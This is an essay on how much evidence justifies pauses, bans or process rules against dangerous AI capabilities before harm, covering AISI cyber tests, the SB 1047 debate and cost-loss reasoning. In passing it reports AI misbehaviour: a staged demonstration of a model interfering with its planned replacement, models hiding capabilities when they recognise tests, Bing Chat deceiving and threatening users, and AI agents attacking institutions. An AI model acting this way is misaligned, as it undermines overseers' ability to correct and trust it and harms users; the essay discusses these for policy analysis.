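# What Evidence Can Justify Costly Action on a Dangerous AI Capability Before Harm Occurs

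## Evidence about a harm that has not happened

Governments usually regulate a dangerous product after it has hurt somebody. But developers and public institutes now test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities before release, and the results are sometimes alarming even though the model has hurt nobody. Such a harm is an *extrapolated risk*, meaning one that has not happened and that people infer from tests, simulations, trends or reasoning. Researchers and officials disagree about how strong that inference must be before a government imposes a pause, a ban, a licence or a limit on release. Persuading voters and lawmakers to accept such a measure is a separate problem that is easy to confuse with this one.

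In a 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model from the American company Anthropic broke into a simulated company network and took it over completely in three of ten attempts. AISI described the test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Suppose a government laboratory reports the same result for an unreleased model to the head of an agency that can delay its release. Nobody has been harmed, and the developer's lawyers tell her that a delay will cost billions of dollars.

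The test showed that the model can carry out a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to about 65%, at the 95% confidence level. This uncertainty may matter less than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 30%, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But this calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. That was true in the test, where the network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts, but it is often false outside the test. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, but would not say whether it could beat well-defended ones.

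She also does not know how many real companies run networks like the simulated one, who would misuse the model, whether its safeguards would stop them, or whether a competitor will release something similar in three months, in which case a delay would achieve little. She could not learn any of this by repeating the test, even a thousand times. Her information also goes out of date quickly. By December, two newer models had solved a harder network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

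### The kinds of evidence available before harm

The evidence is stronger for some AI risks than for others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written by over 100 experts with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, reports robust evidence for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, it reports mostly modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. An official may encounter seven kinds of evidence, each of which can go wrong in a different way.

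A *capability test* measures whether an AI system can do a specified dangerous task, such as taking over that network. A pass shows that the system has the ability under the test's conditions. Failing is weaker evidence, because more computing power or better tools might have produced a pass, and because models have become better at telling a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. They use the term "evaluation gap" for the poor match between a system's test results before release and its usefulness or danger afterwards. High scores often overstate what a system can do in messy practical work, but a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Some studies instead measure *uplift*, which is how much better a person performs a dangerous task with the system than without it. AISI's December test did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is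 one of several limits listed in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

In a *staged demonstration*, researchers build a scenario to show that a system can behave dangerously. For example, they might let a model discover that its operators plan to replace it, and give it the means to interfere. If the model interferes, the behaviour is possible, but the demonstration does not measure how often it would happen in ordinary use. Critics will also reasonably ask how hard the researchers had to push the model to interfere.

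*Simulations and exercises* are about the consequences of a disaster. Officials rehearse a week without a payment system, or epidemiologists compute how a pathogen would spread from one airport. (The simulated network above is instead a setting for a capability test.) Such work is good at finding where a response breaks down, but much worse at estimating how large or likely the disaster would be, because those estimates depend mostly on the designers' own assumptions.

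A *trend projection* extends a series of past measurements into the future. A common series in AI is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Only a projection can give warning of a system that does not exist yet, but it doesn't establish whether the trend will change or whether the measured quantity has much to do with harm. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported AISI's December statement that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow. This is a weaker claim than saying there is evidence that the trend will continue.

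*Expert judgement* can cover what nobody has measured and draw on many pieces of information at once, but outsiders find it hard to check until the outcome is known. AISI had spent five months building its hardest network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. One then did so on the first try, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* recounts. AISI underestimated the models, but other experts may well overestimate them.

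*Insider testimony* comes from people who work for a developer or have had privileged access to one. It may be the only source on what a company knows but has not published. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that companies have a reason not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer can use an engineer's worried email in court. But a witness sees only part of the company, may have a grievance or a loyalty, and describes things that others can seldom verify. Testimony can also affect how much other evidence should be trusted. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they examine.

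The last kind of evidence is the *near miss*, a real event that could easily have caused serious harm but did not. Because it happened outside the laboratory, no one has to extrapolate from laboratory results. But people can read the same near miss as evidence that the system almost failed or that its safeguards worked. A long run without an accident can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues cite that record as one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. A *warning shot* is an incident short of catastrophe that reveals a larger danger and could prompt action. Usage varies, though, and AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) quotes a definition that covers only global catastrophes.

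### Justification and persuasion

Evidence *justifies* a measure when a careful person who understood the evidence, and weighed the measure's drawbacks against the harm it might prevent, would take the measure. Evidence *persuades* when voters and officials act on it. Historically, evidence has sometimes done either one without the other.

In the mid-1990s British doctors found that mad cow disease, which cattle had caught from contaminated feed, had reached humans. The disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering. Yet between 1996 and 1999 opposition to genetically modified crops rose by double digits in many European countries, supermarkets dropped the products, and national bans added up to a de facto moratorium in the European Union. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future and likely effects of advanced AI, partly by comparing it with older technologies, rates the disease's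 relevance to those crops as low. Its list of such cases is a loose guide to cause and effect. AI Impacts also attributes the same surge of opposition to the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and it warns that its compilers did not check every example closely. Still, neither the disease nor the cloning was a good reason to think worse of genetically modified crops.

In 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A year later a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues compare his testimony with recent statements against AI regulation. In their account, the tobacco and fossil fuel industries both used calls for more research to delay rules that the evidence already supported. The comparison with AI is limited because smoking was already killing people when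 the doctor spoke, and epidemiologists could count the deaths. If evidence that strong failed to persuade for years, evidence about a harm that has not happened is even less likely to persuade. But such evidence is also weaker, so demands for more of it are more often sincere.

People arguing about AI regularly confuse the evidence that would justify action with the evidence that would lead people to act. "Nobody will act until something terrible happens" is a prediction about behaviour. Even if it is true, it gives the official in the example no reason to think that waiting is wise. The reverse mistake is as common among researchers, who establish that a danger is real and then expect a law to follow.

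Persuasion also depends on the audience. Voters rarely read test reports. Which side they take matters, and so does the issue's *salience*, meaning how much they care about it compared with prices or health care. If a rule has wide support but low salience, a legislator who opposes it may never lose a vote over it. Legislators can create new powers, so they can raise or lower the standard of evidence by statute. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California AI safety bill in 2024, he asked for an approach grounded in empirical evidence and science. In 2026, after AI agents attacked governments, banks and companies, he published a panel's proposal for an emergency power to shut AI systems down.

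Regulators can use only the powers that legislators give them, and they need a written record to defend their decisions. In the United States, much of that record reaches agencies as public comments on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of such comments, distinguishes "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the choice to the policy they prefer, from "honest brokers", who use it to widen the range of options. The study also considers the worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry supplies so much technical material that it gains control of the decision. Courts act later, when they review a regulator's decision or assign blame for something that has already happened, as in California's suit against OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin treats these institutions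 as separate obstacles. He supports California's shutdown proposal and thinks the state's politicians mostly do too. The proposal is not yet law, and he considers a court challenge a bigger danger to it than Congress.

### Costly measures and process rules

How much evidence an official needs depends on the action it must justify. A *costly measure* is a pause, ban, licence or limit on release that imposes large costs on developers or users. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) describes one example, Anthropic's request in late 2026 that Congress consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. A *process rule* is a duty to test, disclose, report or submit to an audit, and does not itself restrict what a company builds. The frontier-AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted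 are largely process rules, since they concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Casper and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction between "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and "process" regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. They argue that when nobody understands a risk well, a ban may restrict the wrong thing, so limited evidence is a legitimate, though not decisive, reason to postpone one. But they consider limited evidence a reason to adopt disclosure requirements, because disclosure produces more evidence. Their list of 15 such policies includes registration of large models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

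To the objection that the list is burdensome, Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do the most onerous things on it. To the objection that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation, they reply that it might, but only because the information had persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. This second reply seems to me only partly sound, because evidence can persuade policymakers to do more than it justifies. A frightening disclosure can move a legislature further than a careful reading of it would support.

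The two groups overlap. A duty to test before release is a process rule, but if the test takes three months, it also delays release by three months. California's proposed shutdown power raises a different difficulty, because creating it would burden developers little, while using it could burden them heavily. The legislature therefore has to decide how much evidence justifies creating the power, and whoever signs a shutdown order has to decide how much justifies using it. The same set of proposals would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which needs far less justification than creating or using the shutdown power.

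### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early risks ineffective or even harmful interventions that may then become entrenched, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues add that the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited.

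Process rules are the usual suggestion for easing this lack of evidence. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, is meant to have companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the claims. Researchers also want such rules for their own work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers widely agree, asks policymakers to set up reporting by developers that generates evidence. These measures help with later decisions more than with the present one. An official who has a worrying test result and must decide this week whether to delay a release can't use data that a reporting duty will produce in two years.

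A decision-maker has choices between doing nothing and imposing a ban. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This standard of evidence is much lower than proof of danger. The safeguards also cost much less than withholding the models would have.

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and they describe a dilemma between two errors without saying which is worse. There are four views on the *evidentiary bar*, meaning how strong the evidence must be before a given measure is justified. Some people think costly rules need strong evidence first, because a mistaken restriction does damage and is hard to withdraw. Others hold that a large enough possible loss lowers the bar, so even a modest probability of catastrophe can be reason to act. Supporters of *triggers*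 want governments and developers to agree in advance on a test result or event that will set off a stated measure, so that the bar is settled before anyone has money at stake in a particular model. The fourth view is only about persuasion, and holds that people will act only after a visible event, whatever the evidence justifies.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If tests do not predict real danger, triggers are worth little and the demand for strong evidence is harder to meet. People who would act early rely on trends, so their case depends on how far a trend can be projected. Earlier warnings about other dangers show whether governments have acted before the harm, and how often the warning was a *false alarm*, one that led to action against a danger that was absent. The law may require more or less of a regulator than any of these views does. The claim that only visible events persuade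 people can be checked against what persuaded American voters and lawmakers in 2026.

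## The view that costly rules need strong evidence first

The people who urged Governor Newsom to veto California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 made most of the American case for a high evidentiary bar. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), the bill would have required developers whose models cost at least $100 million to train to disclose how they prevent large-scale harm and when they would shut a model down, and would have made them liable for catastrophes. They would also have had to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

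Google, Mozilla and eight Democratic members of Congress from California opposed the bill. The eight, led by Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Newsom on 15 August that methods for understanding and reducing AI safety risks were "still in their infancy". A week earlier, Lofgren had written to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, that she saw "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation, which she thought the bill largely did not address.

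### The cost of acting on a weak inference

Lofgren worried most about open-source models, which anyone may download and modify. She argued that developers would stop releasing them if they were held responsible for what other people did with them, and that small companies that cannot afford to train their own models would lose access. She also thought that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. These predictions were extrapolations, much like those of the bill's supporters. Her only actual example was Meta, which had just kept some advanced models out of Europe because of European rules, and she did not estimate how large the losses would be. Anyone who wants strong evidence of a danger before accepting a rule should also want some evidence of the harm the rule would do. She had better support for leaving open-source models alone,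 because a federal agency had studied their risks and in July advised the government to monitor the models but not restrict them.

Supporters of the bill answered that only a few large firms would have to comply. Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another of the eight, objected to this in a letter to the speaker of the state assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They argued that if the rules apply to only a handful of companies, those companies can influence the regulator to protect their own power, while smaller competitors lose the free models they depend on. Google's opposition is some evidence against this, since Google would have had a reason to support the bill if it expected the bill to protect it.

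A rule based on a poor understanding of the danger may also restrict the wrong thing. Newsom objected that small, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Lofgren and Eshoo pointed out that a weapon-maker needs physical equipment, which federal rules could control, and that a model California kept off the internet could be released in another state and downloaded in California. A coalition letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), criticised the bill more generally for regulating the development of models instead of their misuse. The risk of restricting the wrong thing is probably the best argument for requiring strong evidence, because even if the danger is real, officials who don't know how the harm would come about can't know which rule would prevent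 it.

Mistakes of this kind matter more because legislatures have little incentive to correct them quickly. A legislature that repeals a safety rule risks the blame for the next accident, while few people notice the products that the rule prevented. Firms that have paid to comply may also defend the rule, because it burdens new rivals. And rules on AI development go out of date quickly because even the definition of AI is unstable, according to the notes to a podcast episode from the venture capital firm a16z. Still, some AI rules have been easy to remove. President Trump overturned an executive order on AI 15 months after President Biden issued it in October 2023, as Casper and colleagues note. The worry that rules are hard to repeal applies mainly to statutes and to agencies with staff and budgets.

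Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, adds in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that earlier warnings about AI were false alarms. He recalls that many people called OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". Others had warned that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, and he knew of no meaningful example. Two cases picked by an opponent of regulation cannot show how often such warnings are wrong, and the attacks by AI agents in 2026 weaken his claim about the more powerful models. Casado acknowledges his own bias. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that a venture capitalist "clearly" has one and should be a voice in the debate without driving it.

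### What would count as strong evidence

Taken literally, Lofgren's standard requires observed harm, so nobody could meet it in time to prevent mass casualties. The newsletter Transformer conceded to the bill's critics that nobody had yet seen AI help amateurs design biological weapons, but added that ideally nobody ever would.

Newsom asked for something different in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities. He did not define the phrase, but it seems to mean an account, based on measurement, of what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing. Such an account would include inferences about harms that have not happened, so his standard, unlike hers, can be met before harm occurs.

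Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Governor Newsom was working with Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, and others on an analysis of this kind. The panel he convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as evidence alongside observed harm. A California State Senate press release quotes the panel as writing that evidence of AI helping novices towards weapons of mass destruction, and of loss of control, had grown since its March 2025 draft. California's next frontier AI law, SB 53, was nevertheless largely a process rule.

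More evidence of danger would not have resolved all of Newsom's objections to SB 1047. He faulted the bill for covering only the largest models and for applying strict standards to their most basic functions. In a statement released through the California State Senate, Wiener complained that the governor thought the bill both went too far and did not go far enough, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked a basis in empirical evidence.

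Five days before the veto, seventeen academics, including Li, had published a more careful version of the view in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They ask that evidence meet a "high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". American courts similarly require some regulators to find a "significant risk" before they act. The academics define neither of their phrases, but a rule that commits a government to little would not have to meet their standard. They suggest transparency requirements and perhaps a registry of capable models. They also want laboratory tests that give early warning of dangerous capabilities, so they evidently accept that evidence can come before harm.

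### Marginal risk

Bommasani and colleagues want researchers to study *marginal risk*, the additional danger that AI models pose compared with existing technologies such as search engines. Suppose 1,000 untrained people try to work out how to grow a dangerous virus. Ten succeed using a search engine and a library, and 15 succeed when they also have an AI model. The marginal risk comes from the five extra successes, not all 15. If the library had contained everything in the model's answers, the number would still have been ten, and restricting the model would have prevented nothing, however alarming its answers looked. An uplift study measures this difference for individual users. To estimate the danger to society, researchers would also need to know how many people would try.

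How much a model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. If a developer releases a new model every year and each adds five successes, comparing each model with its predecessor will show only a small change, even though the number will rise from ten to 40 in six years. An official deciding about one release can reasonably use the models already on the market as a baseline, because holding back the new one would not remove them. A legislature writing a rule for all models should compare them with a world that has none.

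Casado uses the term "marginal risk" differently, to mean a new class of risk that requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy", and he would leave existing regulation alone until researchers understand the new risk. The five extra successes might not qualify under his definition, since biological weapons are an old danger that governments already regulate. He credits the approach to leading AI academics, but his version would be much harder to satisfy than theirs.

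### How policy could produce the evidence

In July 2025 the same 17 academics and three others published a fuller account in the journal *Science*. Its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, explains it in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). The account starts from the problem that credible evidence means different things in different fields. Health officials rely on randomised trials and observational data, while economic officials also act on forecasts that draw on theory. AI policy has no settled practice. Almost no evidence about an extrapolated risk would meet the medical standard, though a careful projection might meet the economic one.

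The 20 scholars do not pick either standard. They want AI policy to have what more mature fields have: a recognised way to judge whether a finding is credible and a way to combine findings that conflict. They regard the first international scientific report on AI safety, which brought together nearly 100 experts, as a start. They read the report as showing that AI already causes harm through scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations. For AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, the evidence is only partial and experts make very different predictions. The scholars see this disagreement as a reason for governments to produce more evidence, starting before a model is released.

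They want policymakers to encourage developers to test their models at that stage and to let trusted outsiders test them too. Along with the results, developers and testers should publish how much time and access the testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether they were free to report unfavourable findings. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a reassuring result came from a superficial test. The scholars cite press reports that competition to release models had already reduced the time for internal testing.

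They would also require large developers to disclose their safety practices and test results to the public as well as governments, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the ones who discover harm. Outside researchers who measure how easily someone could misuse a model often have to get around its safeguards, which breaks the terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit. The scholars therefore propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for researchers who follow set rules and responsibly disclose what they find.

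The scholars want governments to monitor harms after a model is released. Developers reveal especially little about how people use their models, and there are no precise standards for what counts as an adverse event, who must report it or whom to notify. The scholars suggest learning from the incident database run by a US cybersecurity agency. Such data could correct a test that overstated or understated the danger, though they would come too late to prevent a sudden catastrophe.

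Some protective measures need hardly any new evidence about AI because they would reduce dangers that exist without it. For example, suppliers of biological materials could take more precautions, and software companies could fix insecure products. An official who lacks the evidence to restrict a model may still have enough to strengthen defences against the harm it might do, which helps answer the charge that a high bar for evidence leaves society undefended.

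### The reply from those who want evidence-seeking rules

Casper and colleagues object to requiring strong evidence for every rule, because a government that postpones transparency rules for lack of evidence also postpones the evidence those rules would produce. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for picking out models by their cost, and Casper and colleagues agree that cost and computing power can be poor measures of danger. They think a substantive rule, such as a ban on some use of a model, needs careful cost-benefit analysis if it relies on such a measure. For a process rule, such as a duty to register a model, they think a crude measure is good enough, because the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

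SB 1047 mixed the two kinds of rule. Transformer described the bill as forcing companies to write safety commitments and keep them, without dictating their content, which is close to a process rule. The bill's liability and shutdown provisions could have cost developers much more. Lofgren and Eshoo supported the public reporting and whistleblower provisions but opposed the bill as a whole. Their disagreement with Casper and colleagues was therefore narrower than the wording of both sides' texts suggests.

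The reply also concerns who holds the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had caused it. Such a report would have helped other researchers, but publishing it was not in the company's interest. Putting dangers in writing also carries legal risk, as Ford's defeat in *Grimshaw v. Ford* showed. When a company has such reasons to avoid writing things down, an official should be less reassured by having seen no evidence of danger.

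The problem extends to universities. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites research finding that 88% of the AI faculty at a handful of prestigious universities had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. Casper and colleagues found that *A Path* did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. The paper later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The 2025 article in *Science* does list company ties. Readers should know about such interests, but they do not make the argument wrong, and several authors without them also signed it.

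To illustrate their historical comparison, Casper and colleagues print three unattributed quotations and ask readers to guess the sources. One comes from the cancer doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, and another from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who thought climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third comes from Lofgren and her colleagues on SB 1047. The quotations are similar, but similar wording is weak evidence of a similar error. The third includes the phrase "current evidence suggests otherwise", which Lofgren had also used in her letter to Wiener. In the letter, it referred specifically to restrictions on open-source models, and she went on to cite the federal study in support.

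Their main comparisons, which also include acid rain and the ozone layer, all involve dangers that turned out to be real. Such a list can show that demands for more evidence sometimes delay necessary action, but not how often, because it leaves out cases where someone demanded more evidence and the danger proved to be absent. Hiscott also sees a limit to the tobacco analogy, since some AI company leaders publicly warn about their own technology. She mentions the cynical explanation that they hope to persuade regulators to rely on them, but even if that is true, they are not behaving as the cigarette companies did.

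### What the reply supports

The case for process rules survives these criticisms because it does not depend on the tobacco comparison. It requires only that the rules be fairly cheap and produce useful information. When Casper and colleagues compared countries in February 2025, the United States had fully adopted one of their 15 evidence-seeking goals, a government AI institute, while the European Union had adopted nine. The academics who asked for a high standard of evidence in 2024 now recommend many of the same measures, and they too warn that governments and industries have used demands for evidence to justify inaction.

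A pause is harder to defend on these grounds. It adds some evidence if researchers use the time to run tests, but it also cuts off information about how a model behaves in ordinary use, and its burdens begin immediately. An official who suspects that a developer is hiding something does not yet know what is hidden or how bad it is, but does have good reason to demand the documents and, if the developer refuses, perhaps to hold up the release until it complies. That narrow delay would need much less evidence than a pause based on the claim that the model is too dangerous to release.

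The demand for strong evidence still largely holds for pauses and bans, but neither Lofgren's letters nor *A Path* states what result would be enough. A standard based only on the strength of the evidence also treats a small possible loss the same as an enormous one, partly because some supporters of this view consider any probability for the enormous one meaningless. And officials cannot fairly conclude that the evidence for a pause falls short if nobody has examined it. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports by US states, found that industry had disproportionate influence in the committees and that the reports hardly considered slowing or refusing AI. The study mentions the precautionary principle as an alternative, which would put the burden of proof on those who promote the technology.

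## The view that a large enough loss lowers the bar

An orchard owner may sensibly pay to protect a crop from damaging weather that has only a 5% chance of arriving, because the crop is worth far more than the protection. Many people who want early action on AI reason the same way. They accept that the evidence for a catastrophe is incomplete, but think the loss would be large enough to justify acting anyway. However large the possible loss, a measure is justified only if it has a good enough chance of preventing that loss at a low enough cost.

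### The cost–loss rule

Weather forecasters have had a simple rule for such decisions since the early twentieth century. David Richardson derives it in *Predictability and economic value* for someone who will lose an amount L if bad weather comes, but who can avoid the loss by paying C beforehand. If the probability of bad weather is p, not paying costs pL on average, while paying always costs C. So it is better to pay when pL is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L.

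Richardson quotes estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for this ratio in orchards, 0.03 in raisin drying and 0.125 in gritting winter roads. A council should therefore grit its roads when the chance of ice is above about one in eight, but an orchard owner who waited for odds that high would lose money. The probability that justifies acting differs between decisions, so the evidentiary bar has to depend on the measure.

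Most measures avert only part of a loss. Let e be the share that the measure averts. If an official acts, society pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. If she does nothing, society expects to lose pL. Acting is cheaper on average when

p × e × L > C

which means that p has to be greater than C/(eL). Richardson reaches the same result by dividing the cost of acting by the part of the loss that acting can prevent.

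Suppose that delaying a model costs $50 billion and would halve the loss from a disaster. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the delay would avert $5 trillion, so it is worth its cost when the probability of the disaster is above 1%. If the disaster would cost $200 billion, the delay would avert only $100 billion, so the probability has to be above 50%. The same test results could therefore justify the delay in the first case but not in the second.

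These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Weather forecasters can compare their probabilities with what happened on thousands of days and correct any bias, and Richardson's rule assumes that they have done so. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. A test result should change p by an amount that depends on how often the test is wrong, but someone has to supply a starting value. Estimates of L may be no more reliable. Maciej Kuziemski, a policy fellow who argues in the Gulf Times for precaution about AI, mentions a comparison of 19 studies of automation in which predicted job losses ranged from 1.8 million to 2 billion. If estimates of L differed by as much, the threshold would differ by a factor of about 1,000.

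The rule also minimises the average expense over many occasions, but a civilisation that suffers a catastrophe may not get many more such occasions. Richardson shows that a person who especially dislikes large losses should act at a lower probability than C/L. In 2025 work on warnings of severe events, Stephenson calculates both the average of total losses and how much they vary. Both points favour earlier action, but neither indicates how much earlier a government should act.

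### When the measure may not work

The measure's effectiveness, e, matters as much as p and L because the three are multiplied together, but arguments for early action usually concentrate on p and L. The table keeps the cost at $50 billion and shows how high the probability of the disaster must be to justify the measure as it becomes less effective.

| Share of the loss averted (e) | Needed probability if L = $10 trillion | Needed probability if L = $200 billion |
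|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5% | Never worth it |
| 0.01 | 50% | Never worth it |
| 0 or below | Never worth it | Never worth it |

A pause in one country might avert little of the loss if developers elsewhere carry on. It could even make e negative, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose an official thinks a pause is equally likely to avert half of the loss or to increase it by 30%. The average value of e is then 0.1, so the $10 trillion disaster must have a probability of at least 5%, instead of 1%, to justify the pause. If the average is zero or below, the pause is not worth its cost however large L is, so the size of the danger alone is not a sufficient reason for a pause.

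Averages can mislead here too. For example, there might be two equally likely situations in which a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a pause would cost $50 billion. In the first, only one company could build the dangerous system, the chance of disaster is 0.5%, and a pause would avert 90% of the loss. In the second, many companies could build it, the chance is 3.5%, and a pause would avert only 10%. The pause is worth $45 billion in the first situation and $35 billion in the second, so on average it is worth $40 billion, less than its cost. Multiplying the average chance of disaster (2%) by the average share of the loss averted (50%) instead gives $100 billion, twice the cost. This figure is too high because the pause works worst where the danger is greatest. That may well be true of AI, because competition between many developers plausibly makes accidents more likely and a pause harder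 to enforce.

### Learning and irreversibility

The rule assumes that the official decides once, with what she knows today. If she may know more in three months, she can also wait and decide then.

Suppose the disaster would cost $10 trillion and a permanent restriction would cost $50 billion and avert half the loss, as before, but the probability of disaster is only 0.8%. The restriction is then worth $40 billion, less than it costs, so she should not impose it. But suppose the 0.8% is an average over a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, with a 4% probability of disaster, and an 80% chance that it is harmless. A three-month study would find out which, and holding the model back during the study would cost $5 billion. If the model proves dangerous, the restriction is worth $200 billion, and she gains $150 billion by imposing it. A 20% chance of that gain makes the study worth $30 billion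 on average, or $25 billion after the cost of the delay. She should therefore hold the model back for three months, even though the evidence does not justify a permanent restriction.

The result depends on how likely the study is to give an answer. If the chance is only 50%, the delay is worth $10 billion, and if it is below one in six, the delay loses money. The result also assumes that the company cannot withdraw the model after release. If the company could withdraw it within a day, she could let people use it during the study, provided that the disaster was unlikely to come first.

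Economists worked out this kind of reasoning for the natural environment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), concluded that efficient policy would generally place some restriction on an activity that might do irreversible damage. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that somebody could clear for farming. A cleared forest cannot be restored, but an owner who preserves it this year can still clear it next year, after learning whether it contains anything valuable. Quasi-option value is the gain from being able to wait for that information. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis omits this value if it compares only clearing the forest now with preserving it forever. Waiting has no such value if nobody will learn anything in the meantime.

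In the AI debate, opponents of a rule want to wait before regulating, and supporters want developers to wait before releasing. The same theory can support either side, depending on which step is harder to undo. The OECD chapter describes this problem in climate policy, where a government that acts may spend money it cannot recover, while one that delays allows warming it cannot reverse. During a pause on AI, a company may permanently lose customers and staff. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot recall the copies, but one that keeps the weights on its own servers can at least switch the model off. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger reason to delay publishing weights than to delay launching a service that the company can withdraw. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that irreversibility is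 a matter of degree, and that delay can gradually reduce the benefits of an action or make it too late to work.

Even when the damage is permanent, the prospect of learning more can favour either waiting or early caution. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) compared two imaginary economies that consume a substance which may turn out to be toxic. Both face the same risk, but in one of them scientists will learn more about it later. People there have a reason to delay sacrifices until they know how bad the damage is, which the economists call "learn then act". They also have a reason to make sacrifices early, "act then learn", because the findings may be alarming and people would then wish they had consumed less.

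Which of the two reasons is stronger depends on people's attitude to risk. *Absolute risk aversion* measures how much a person dislikes risk, and *absolute prudence* measures how much more she saves when her future becomes less certain. Gollier and colleagues found that, leaving aside irreversibility, learning justifies earlier prevention only if absolute prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. In one standard model, where relative risk aversion is a constant γ and consumption is c, absolute risk aversion is γ/c and absolute prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition holds only if γ is less than 1. Published estimates of γ ranged from 0.1 to 100.

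Irreversibility pushes towards caution. In one of their simulations, with γ at 0.5, better information cut early consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when past consumption was irreversible. But with γ at 2, the effects of better information and irreversibility worked against each other, and the result could go either way. *Option Value and Precaution*, a later encyclopedia article by Gollier and Treich, concluded that the case for acting early because science will progress has "a weak economic basis". The usual argument that irreversible harm calls for early action is thus plausible, but it needs assumptions that its supporters seldom state.

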